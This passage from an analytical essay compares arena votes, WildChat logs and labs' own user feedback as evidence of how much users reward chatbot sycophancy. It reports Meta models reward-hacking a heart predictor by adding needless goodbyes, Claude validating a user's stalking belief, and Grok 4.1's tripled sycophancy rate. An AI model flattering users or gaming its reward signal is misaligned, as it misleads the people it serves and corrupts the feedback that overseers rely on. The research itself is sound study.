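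But Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts. To test the effect of this training, Han and colleagues built three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. They gave each version to randomly chosen users until it had answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
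| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.7% to 18.7% for the version with a weight of 0.1, and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the one with a weight of 0.3. The intervals should probably be wider, because Han and colleagues treat every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts.

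P[Love] had predicted somewhat larger gains. Its average scores rose by 18% and 33%, while the actual increases were 9.7% and 28%. Both predictions fall just inside the confidence intervals, so chance could explain the difference. It could also be an early sign that the model was learning to exploit the predictor's mistakes, a familiar problem when a model is trained on a predictor's scores.

As the weight on hearts rose, the most visible change was in the chatbot's tone, which became more positive and bubbly, with more exclamation marks. The rate of hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The answers barely changed in length, but that doesn't mean Meta's users are indifferent to length, because Han and colleagues had made sure that length did little to raise the P[Love] score.

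The models also started saying goodbye for no reason. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Both models trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes kept wishing users a fantastic rest of their day while they typed gibberish. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend.

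Arena votes could not have predicted the goodbyes, because the goodbyes result from when people tend to leave hearts. HH, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew, was instead too eager to keep people talking. Training on different signals from users can push two chatbots in different directions, even if their users like the same things.

Two of Han and colleagues' other findings are closer to sycophancy than the change in tone is, though they didn't measure sycophancy itself. P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, much like the reward models that other researchers trained on arena votes and WildChat. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

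P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users often left hearts on answers they believed were correct. It might therefore reward a warm answer that agreed with a mistake. Han and colleagues concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone and style, and that a lab should combine it with separate checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

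In a side experiment relevant to comparing thumbs with arena votes, Han and colleagues took the helpful half of HH-RLHF and kept one answer at random from each pair. They labelled it 1 if the crowdworker had preferred it and 0 if not, so the data resembled thumbs ratings. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs. Switching from pairs to single labels therefore loses little information by itself, although the crowdworkers had still seen both answers.

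### Thumbs ratings at Anthropic

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled 563,612 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. (Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of crowdworkers' preferences.)

An AI classifier flagged interactions that might distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. In a typical case of distorted beliefs, Claude agreed that coincidences and technical glitches proved someone was stalking the user. Distorted values include cases where Claude called a user's partner a narcissist and the user accepted that judgment. Distorted actions include sending romantic messages written entirely by Claude. The classifier flagged fewer than 10% of the rated interactions as moderate or severe.

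Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average in all three categories. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but much lower when they seemed to have acted against their own values. The lower ratings are partly built into the definition, since the signs included users saying they regretted what they had done.

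The first category is the closest to sycophancy. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude conversations, the researchers found that Claude most often risked distorting beliefs through sycophantic validation and seldom invented falsehoods of its own. The ratings for distorted values are consistent with the arena votes, where agreement had its largest margins on moral and interpersonal claims. The third category has less to do with sycophancy, because someone who asks for a message and gets a usable one has an obvious reason to be pleased.

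These ratings don't show that users would have disliked a more careful answer. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated one in which Claude had disagreed. People looking for confirmation may also give high ratings whatever they are told. The subject of the conversation is less likely to explain the ratings, because Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across subjects.

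Timing could account for part of the difference. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 74% in the last three months of 2024 to about 83% in the second half of 2025, and flagged interactions became more common over the same period. Sharma and colleagues compared the flagged interactions with the average for the whole period. Even if users had rated flagged and unflagged interactions the same way in every month, the flagged ones would have had a thumbs-up share up to about 3 percentage points above that average.

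A second analysis, which examined which subjects became more popular, has the same problem. In months when more of the rated conversations were about mental health, a larger share of those conversations were flagged (a correlation of 0.92). For software development the correlation was −0.92. Sharma and colleagues consider whether people might be drawn to subjects where Claude is more willing to validate them. But flagged interactions were becoming more common in general, so any growing subject would tend to show a positive correlation and any shrinking subject a negative one.

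### What Anthropic's preference model rewards

A lab doesn't have to train its chatbot to match its users' tastes exactly. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, rewards the kind of behaviour users had rated highly.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that ended with a chance to answer badly, such as by confirming a conspiracy theory or making a decision for the user. They kept the 360 that most often drew bad answers from a smaller Claude model told to validate everything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each of these prompts without that instruction, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each answer supported the distortion.

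The preference model had to pick the best answer from a growing number of candidates, up to all 32. If it favoured distorting answers, their share of its picks would rise as the number of candidates grew, and if it favoured other answers, that share would fall. The share stayed about the same. For comparison, the researchers simulated one preference model that always picked a distorting answer when it could, and another that always avoided them.

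So Anthropic's preference model neither encouraged this behaviour much nor discouraged it. Sharma and colleagues contrast this with the raw ratings, which would suggest a strong preference for it. But the two results are compatible even if Anthropic did nothing to correct for users' tastes. The ratings come from different conversations with different people, while the preference model compares answers to the same prompt. If people who seek validation simply give more thumbs-up ratings, a model trained only on those ratings might also score the answers about equally.

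The test also covers behaviour that many people would consider good. In one example, a user who is tired, hungry and behind on a report asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The test counts an answer that tells the user to stop and eat immediately as distorting, but not one that gives nearly the same advice and hands the decision back. The preference model scored the first at 0.838 and the second at −0.139. It may well give high scores to direct instructions and low scores to confirming delusions, and the two effects could cancel out in the overall result.

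Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference. The prompts were also synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the result can't show how often the preference model would reward distortion in ordinary conversations.

### Grok 4.1 on live traffic, in the arena and on a sycophancy test

Grok 4.1 is a rare case where a lab has published a preference rate from its own users, an arena score and a measure of sycophancy for the same model. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company gave early builds to a growing share of users between November 1 and 14, 2025, without announcing it, and ran blind side-by-side comparisons on live traffic. Users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time, which would be a lead of about 106 points on the arena's scale.

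Grok 4.1 also did very well in the arena. Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, took first place with 1483 points, and the version that answers immediately came second with 1465. Grok 4 had ranked 33rd. VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* reports that the lead was short-lived.

The sycophancy results are in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), released on the same day. xAI used a test from the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, in which a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and says they think it is nitrogen but aren't sure. A sycophantic model agrees, although the correct answer is hydrogen.

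| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | Grok 4.1, immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 7% | 19% | 23% |
| Rate of lying under pressure | 43% | 49% | 46% |

The sycophancy rate roughly tripled, even though xAI had trained Grok 4.1 to give less sycophantic answers and reported that this training worked. Both can be true if the rest of the training raised sycophancy more than this part reduced it. The figure in the second row, which comes from a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has an incentive to lie, rose only slightly.

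The rest of the training concentrated on style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. xAI used other AI models to score the answers because these qualities can't be checked against a correct answer. One of its examples shows the change in manner with a user who misses their cat. The older model offers sympathy and asks for a favourite memory, while the new one calls the ache "brutal", tells the user that they gave the cat a good life, and closes with a heart.

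In this one case, xAI's own users and arena voters agreed that Grok 4.1 was an improvement, but it was also more sycophantic. The figures don't show that people preferred it for that reason, since it was also warmer and, by xAI's measurements, made fewer factual errors when it answered immediately with web search. The sycophancy test covers only wrong guesses about facts, which are probably a small part of what people discuss with Grok, and a model could fail it without complimenting the user.

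The three comparisons may not have the same baseline. xAI doesn't name the "previous production model" that users saw, while the sycophancy figures are for Grok 4. The live comparisons also used preliminary builds, which may have differed from the final version. Readers therefore can't check whether the 106-point lead among xAI's users matches the lead in the arena.

It is unclear how much Grok's users shaped the model. xAI says it used data from users in the model's initial training and reinforcement learning from human feedback later. Its privacy policy allows it to use thumbs ratings to improve its service. But Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* finds that the company doesn't directly disclose what role usage data plays in training.

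By April 2026 xAI had changed its approach. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists sycophancy among the harmful tendencies it assesses, and describes using a language model during training to judge how severe such behaviour is and reduce the reward accordingly. Like OpenAI with GPT-5, xAI can now penalise flattery in training even where users like it.

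## How arena voters and logged users differ from a lab's own users

Arena voters and WildChat users aren't a random sample of any lab's users. They ask about different things, express approval in different ways, and usually talk to a chatbot that knows nothing about them. Any of these differences could make public data overstate or understate how much a lab's own users reward flattery.

### The people behind the public data

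Researchers know little about who votes in the arena. The vote log that LMSYS released in August 2024 identifies each voter only by a code derived from a network address, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The log records the language of the prompt, but not the voter's age, gender or job. The French government's arena doesn't collect these details either, though *compar:IA* describes that arena's users as mostly people already interested in AI or digital tools.

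OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people with typically female names now account for most ChatGPT usage, and that more than half of active users mainly write in a language other than English. Findeis and colleagues' arena results come entirely from English conversations. This difference in language may not matter much, since the margin for agreement in Community Alignment was close to zero both in English and overall.

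Unlike ChatGPT's own users, WildChat's users escaped the usual limits on how much a person can use ChatGPT, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out. That would attract heavy users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's mix of tasks most resembled that of Bing Copilot's most active users, who do more complex and professional work with it. Requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55% of WildChat's conversations over the study period, but only from 6% to 12% of Copilot's. WildChat may differ less from ChatGPT, because Copilot is attached to a search engine, where people mostly look things up.

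Much of WildChat consists of scripted requests rather than conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of near-identical prompts late in the dataset, for tasks such as translation, and left out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of them. Scripts don't respond to flattery, so unless researchers remove these prompts, WildChat will understate how often people do.

### What people ask about

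The best comparison of topics comes from *How2Everything* (2026), a paper about step-by-step instructions. It takes the topic shares from OpenAI's own study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), and applies the same labelling rules to LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. These are some of the 23 categories:

| Topic | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
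| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Fiction writing | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Questions about the model itself | 0.4% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

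Health and relationships together make up 7.6% of ChatGPT's conversations, 2.9% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.9% of those in WildChat. People may badly want reassurance on these subjects, and arena voters favored agreement by larger margins on moral and interpersonal claims and when the stakes were high. So the public data probably understate how much a lab's own users reward flattery. The effect on an overall average should be modest, because most ChatGPT conversations are about other things.

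Most of the gap comes from health. The share of conversations about relationships is only slightly higher for ChatGPT than for LMSYS-Chat-1M, so the gap should matter less for using arena data to study quarrels. But even a small share of ChatGPT's traffic is a large number of conversations. *How2Everything* estimates that people ask ChatGPT for how-to advice tens to hundreds of millions of times a day. At that level of use, they would bring up relationships or personal reflection at least two million times a day.

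LMSYS-Chat-1M is also an imperfect guide to the arena. Its conversations date from 2023, and many come from a demonstration page where nobody voted. *Search Arena* (2025) gives more recent data on one part of the audience, the users of an arena for models that can search the web. Its 11,650 users came from 136 countries, and the most common topics in their English prompts were technology comparisons (22.0%), market analysis (12.3%) and entertainment characters (10.6%). Health was among the less common topics. These users don't seem to discuss personal matters such as their marriages, though people may bring different questions to an arena built for web search than to other arenas.

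WildChat users also appear to use chatbots for work more than people on ChatGPT itself do. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classified 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia and found that most were related to work. In most of them, the user wanted the chatbot to produce something, such as a translation, rather than to inform or advise. On ChatGPT itself, non-work messages grew from 53% to more than 70% of usage, according to OpenAI researchers quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. The true gap could be narrower, because Ma and colleagues counted academic requests as work and Australians may not be typical of WildChat users. Their study also found that self-expression, a category that includes relationships, chitchat and role play, became more common over time.

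"A lab's own users" can also mean different groups. OpenAI's study covered only consumer accounts. OpenAI's newest figures, in *Signals individual data* (2026), run to September 2026 but also leave out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use. Feedback from people who use a coding agent at work may resemble the public data more than feedback from the ChatGPT app does.

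The subjects that are scarce in public data are also ones on which Anthropic has found Claude to be unusually sycophantic. For its 2026 study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, Anthropic took a million Claude conversations from March and April, kept about 639,000 from different users, and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These rates measure Claude's behaviour, not users' reactions to it, but they suggest that a lab gets much of its feedback on flattery from conversations that outsiders rarely see.

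### Tests, secrets and closed minds

*compar:IA* warns that arena visitors may write short, simplified prompts to test the models rather than to get something done. Suppose a visitor types that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, knowing this is false, and votes for the model that corrects it. Someone who believes the claim and repeats it to ChatGPT may be less pleased to be corrected. Test prompts like this one would make arena voters look more tolerant of correction than ordinary users are.

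The French arena may publish any prompt, and *compar:IA* reports that users are often reluctant to enter work-related or confidential questions. They are presumably also reluctant to describe an affair or a worrying lump. The resulting shortage of serious personal questions should again make public data understate the reward for flattery.

User openness may have the opposite effect. Of the three preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared, the arena had the largest share of users who were unreceptive to disagreement, and the arena margins showed that such users reward agreement more. If ChatGPT's users are more open than arena voters, the arena overstates how much ChatGPT's users like agreement.

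Without a comparable figure for ChatGPT or Claude, nobody outside the labs can tell whether arena voters are more closed than a lab's own users. The comparison datasets came from paid annotators, who had less reason to resist changing their minds than someone with a real problem, so a lab's users may be as closed as arena voters or more so. An AI grader may also mislabel test prompts, marking a blunt assertion as closed when the person wrote it to test the model and would be delighted to see it object.

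### Choosing between two answers and rating one

Arena voters see two answers, while users who press thumbs-up usually see only one. If a voter asks whether last night's rice is safe to reheat and gets one yes and one no, the voter at least learns that the answers disagree. A user who gets only the yes has no reason to doubt it and may well press thumbs-up. In cases like this, arena votes would understate how much flattery improves thumbs ratings.

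The comparison can also work against the frank answer. A user who might accept a polite correction on its own may find it cold beside a warm answer that takes their side. An arena vote would then record a preference for flattery that a thumbs rating would miss. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to randomly assign users to see either both answers or only one.

The French arena offers a partial test, because its users can react to individual messages as well as vote on whole conversations, and the government publishes both kinds of feedback. A researcher could check whether agreeable answers do better in the reactions than in the votes. But these users see both answers when they react, so the reactions aren't quite like thumbs ratings in a product.

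Another problem with thumbs ratings is that pleased and displeased users may not be equally likely to leave one. Suppose a chatbot gives a frank answer to 10,000 people and a flattering one to 10,000 others, and half of each group is pleased. In both groups, 2% of the pleased users press thumbs-up. Of the people annoyed by the frank answer, 2% press thumbs-down. Most of the people who find the flattery hollow don't care enough to rate it, and only 0.5% of them press either button.

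| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased users | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Displeased users | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Thumbs-up ratings | 100 | 100 |
| Thumbs-down ratings | 100 | 25 |
| Share of ratings that are thumbs-up | 50% | 80% |

The flattering answer scores 30 points higher even though people liked the two answers equally. The bias would run the other way if compliments drove people to complain, as happened with some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study. The example also shows that a high overall score doesn't mean most users were pleased. Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of the rated Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, and the last column has the same score even though half of all users were displeased.

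Arena votes are less exposed to this problem because each vote compares two answers. A voter who is quick to complain judges the frank answer and the flattering one together. If people vote only when one answer stands out, that can still distort the results somewhat, but it can't give one answer more ratings than the other.

Single ratings also depend on what users have come to expect. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tracks 1.26 million arena votes between May 2023 and August 2024 in which neither model had changed. For the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs of models that met often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. Individual voters grew harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been.

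Preferences between the two models were much more stable. Among the 2024 votes that had a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. A "both are bad" vote resembles a thumbs-down because the voter judges the answers against their own standard. A lab that compared this year's thumbs ratings with last year's could therefore conclude that an unchanged model had got worse. The study didn't cover flattery, so it can't show whether people also become harder to impress with compliments. But it gives a good reason to compare models using ratings from the same period.

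Arena voters usually compare answers from different companies' models, while a lab mostly compares versions of its own. Prolific attributed about 60% of the pooled effect of sycophancy in its panel to differences between models. Two versions of one chatbot are likely to be closer in ability than two models from across the market, so unadjusted arena votes probably overstate how much flattery alone would help a model in a lab's own test. Differences in ability could still affect the lab's test, since a new version may improve in several ways at once.

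### When the chatbot knows the user

An arena voter talks to two models that have no information about them, while commercial chatbots can store past conversations or condense them into a profile of the user. If the woman who stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets has told her chatbot over several months that she distrusts doctors and is proud of looking after herself, it can use those details to write a much more persuasive compliment.

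Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether such information makes chatbots more sycophantic. They used profiles of 953 fictional people to create 3,298 messages, each designed to get a chatbot to agree with one of those people. They gave the messages to 14 models, either on their own or after a one-paragraph profile, a conversation of about 32,000 tokens, or both. To check that length alone wasn't responsible for any effect, they also used a long conversation about unrelated questions in science, mathematics and coding.

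| Context added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the same person | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long science conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Long science conversation without a profile | −1.45 |

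All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when the matching profile came right before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect, perhaps because of the added distance. Personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement even when it came from a different fictional person, so the models may have been responding partly to its personal tone.

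This is a stress test, not an estimate for real products. The profiles were accurate and complete, and the messages were written to exploit them. By contrast, a real chatbot's memory may hold little more than a user's job and favourite recipes.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They recruited American college students who already used chatbots regularly and asked them to send their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks. The 38 who completed the study sent an average of 90 queries each, whereas the paper gives an average of 2.5 turns for WildChat.

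They then gave each student's history to five models, either as the raw conversation or as a short memory profile, and asked for advice on personal disputes. An AI judge checked whether the advice assigned any fault to the person asking. With a memory profile, sycophantic agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic with the raw conversation (25%) but not with the profile, and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either. Memory therefore doesn't always make a chatbot more sycophantic, and the newest of these models may have been trained to resist this effect.

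Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since an invented conversation not taken from any student also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' science conversation had the opposite effect, so the content of a long conversation seems to matter as well as its length.

Jain and colleagues also had the students rate how closely political explanations matched their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. An arena voter who asks a single political question gives a model much less information about their views.

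Both studies measured how the chatbots behaved, not whether people liked it. The students rated only whether an explanation reflected their views. The studies do show that users of a chatbot with memory may meet more flattery, and a more personal kind, than arena voters do. If these users enjoy it as much as arena voters enjoy the ordinary kind, production feedback will reward flattery more than the public data do. Some may find it intrusive instead, and public data can't settle the question because the flattery in them isn't personal.

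### Coming back to the same chatbot

A lab can see whether a user returns to its chatbot, while an arena visitor who returns gets two models of the site's choosing. Experiments are the best public evidence on whether flattery brings people back. In Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the evidence comes from two of them, with 1,604 participants in all. (Myra Cheng also led the work on social sycophancy in advice datasets.)

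In the first experiment, 804 people read about a dispute, such as a quarrel with relatives, and imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Each then read one AI answer that either took that person's side or agreed with Reddit. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

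| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Stated willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Each participant judged one assistant without seeing the other, as a user does with a thumbs rating. Participants still rated the sycophantic one higher, so the preference doesn't depend on seeing two answers side by side. The effect on rated quality was moderate, about a third of a standard deviation in the live experiment, judging by the published confidence interval. The effect on willingness to return was about as large in standard deviations, so the bigger percentage in the table doesn't mean that usage measures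 would reward flattery more than ratings do.

However, the other version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat people's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from people disliking being condemned. Most commercial chatbots would be gentler. Willingness to return was also a stated intention after a single conversation, and people don't always do what they say they will.

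*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed the first of these problems by adding a neutral assistant. In one experiment, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled assistants. One supported their views, another presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned their reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and formatting. Participants then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to.

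The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, against the 33.3% expected by chance. The published test statistic implies that the other two received 25% and 20%, so 69% of people who chose either the sycophantic assistant or the runner-up chose the sycophantic one. That is higher than the 59% of arena votes that went to the more agreeable answer when the two differed. But the experiment covered only personal advice, and its assistants were built to differ sharply in how much they agreed with users.

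People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than others to explain their choice by saying the assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up may therefore mean that someone felt understood, even if they learned nothing. Each person had also tried the alternatives before choosing, so seeing a franker assistant was not enough to put most people off flattery.

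The sycophantic assistant's appeal lasted throughout a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues. Some participants had no assistant, and the rest discussed personal problems with one of the same three kinds of assistant in 12 sessions. Those with the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one. The feeling of being understood grew over time, and grew faster with the sycophantic assistant, even though none of the assistants remembered earlier sessions. By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

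These results make it less likely that users quickly tire of agreement, at least when the chatbot is otherwise sensible. They don't show that flattery keeps people using a product, because participants earned a bonus for finishing, and the dropout rate (about 16% among those with an assistant) did not differ significantly between the three kinds of assistant. Outside an experiment, people who found the challenging assistant tiresome could have left. The sycophantic group also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), a drawback that thumbs ratings and return visits would not reveal.

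Both sets of experiments suggest that some differences between users matter less than one might expect. Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that significantly changed the effects of sycophancy, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study the main effects didn't depend on agreeableness, social ties or prior trust in AI. If that holds more widely, differences in personality between arena voters and ChatGPT users are less of a concern than differences in what they discuss. But both groups of researchers used paid online participants, and Ibrahim and colleagues recruited only Americans.

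Over time, users can also sort themselves between products. Someone who dislikes a gushing chatbot may switch to a rival, leaving behind people who enjoy it or don't mind. The lab's feedback would then be more favorable to flattery than votes from people who never chose that chatbot. A lab with a blunt chatbot might see the reverse.

The table summarizes these differences. Its last column gives the likely direction of the error from applying the public result directly to a lab's own users.

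| Difference | Basis | Public data probably… |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer conversations about health and relationships | Topic labels for ChatGPT and two public datasets | Understate the reward for flattery |
| Scripted prompts in WildChat | Analysis of the logs | Understate it |
| More test prompts and fewer private questions | The French arena's account of its users | Understate it |
| More users closed to disagreement in the arena | Comparison with annotators, not with a lab's users | Overstate it if a lab's users are more open |
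| Arena answers from models of unequal strength | Regression on a recruited panel's votes | Overstate it |
| Two answers visible instead of one | Reasoning only | Could err either way |
| Unequal rates of rating among pleased and displeased users | Invented example | Could err either way |
| No profile or memory | Experiments on chatbots' behaviour | Understate it if users like personalised flattery |
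| No continuing use of one chatbot | Experiments on trust, choice and stated intentions | Understate it if flattery grows more appealing with use |
| Users who have chosen the product | Reasoning only | Understate it for a flattering product, overstate it for a blunt one |

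## Estimating production effects from public data

Public data contain too few conversations about health and relationships. Researchers can correct for that with simple arithmetic, but differences in how people judge the answers are harder to correct for.

### Reweighting the margins

The correction takes the public agreeability margin for each kind of conversation, then averages these margins according to the lab's mix of conversations:

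expected margin = p_1·m_1 + p_2·m_2 + p_3·m_3 + …

Each p is the share of the lab's conversations of one kind, and each m is the public margin for that kind. Survey researchers use the same method, called post-stratification, to correct a sample that has, for example, too few older people.

The formula assumes that people having the same kind of conversation judge answers alike in both settings. Suppose that an arena voter and a ChatGPT user have each lied to a friend and ask whether that was fine. On average, people like the voter must favour agreement exactly as much as people like the ChatGPT user. To see what happens if they don't, let q stand for the arena's shares and M for the margins among the lab's own users:

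lab's margin − arena's margin = sum of (p − q)·m + sum of p·(M − m)

Reweighting removes the part with (p − q), which comes from differences in the conversations. It leaves the part with (M − m), which comes from differences in how people judge them, and outsiders have no data on M.

Here is an example with two hypothetical chatbots, one for general use and one that people mostly ask for advice. The shares are invented, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the margins.

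| Claim | Share, general chatbot | Share, advice chatbot | Arena margin | HH-RLHF margin | Community Alignment margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | 60% | 35% | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | 25% | 20% | +7.8 | +9.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral | 10% | 30% | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | 5% | 15% | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

With the arena margins, the estimate for the general chatbot is 0.60 × 14.2 + 0.25 × 7.8 + 0.10 × 19.6 + 0.05 × 23.4 = 13.6 points. The same calculation gives the other estimates:

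| Source of the margins | General chatbot | Advice chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | +13.6 | +15.9 |
| HH-RLHF | +12.8 | +12.0 |
| Community Alignment | +3.0 | +2.3 |

Tripling the share of moral claims raises the arena estimate by 2.3 points. Switching from the arena to Community Alignment lowers the estimate for the advice chatbot by 13.6 points, about six times as much. More advice lowers the estimate when the margins come from HH-RLHF or Community Alignment, because those annotators didn't share the arena voters' strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims.

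No other mix of these four kinds would close the gap between the arena and Community Alignment, because a weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest values. Those values are +7.8 and +23.4 for the arena, and −2.3 and +4.1 for Community Alignment. Knowing what a lab's users talk about therefore helps little without knowing which group they resemble.

The example is only an illustration, partly because the published categories overlap. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give each arena conversation an average of 1.87 subject labels, so real shares would add up to more than 100%. A proper estimate would need separate groups for conversations that are only factual, only moral, or both. The four kinds also leave out many conversations where the preference is weaker, which is why both arena estimates exceed the arena's overall margin of +8.6.

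Reweighting also magnifies the noise in small groups. If the arena figure for invalid moral claims is off by 14 points, which could be its margin of error, the estimate for the general chatbot will be off by 0.7 points and the one for the advice chatbot by 2.1, which is nearly the whole difference between the two estimates.

### Whose conversations to count

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), a survey of 1,999 AI users, warns that reweighting a sample of AI users to match the whole adult population would add bias, because AI users tend to be younger and better educated than other adults.

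Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, reweighted chatbot votes to census data, using an earlier round of Prolific's panel. Their ranking therefore estimates what American and British adults would prefer, which may differ from what ChatGPT's users prefer. Age made the largest difference of the three traits they studied. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. These are rankings of models, so they don't show whether age affects how much people like flattery.

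*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) used DICES, a set of safety ratings, to simulate mismatches between a sample and the population of interest. Differences in content played a larger role than differences between raters. This result comes from one dataset about safety, but it suggests that a researcher who can adjust for only one of the two should adjust for the content of the conversations.

The right shares also depend on how the lab uses its feedback. If the lab trains on thumbs ratings, the estimate should use the mix of rated conversations. If it compares return visits, the estimate should use the mix among all its users. The two can differ a lot. Meta's users, for example, left most of their hearts in a few kinds of conversation. Outsiders don't know either mix in enough detail, because the published breakdowns of ChatGPT's traffic cover topics but not how often users' claims are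 valid or how open users are to disagreement. A lab could publish those shares without releasing any conversations.

### From a preference to a trained model

Even an exact margin for a lab's users wouldn't reveal how sycophantic a model trained on their feedback would become. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the connection for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which raises the reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. After training, the probability of each answer is proportional to

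(probability before training) × e^(β·r)

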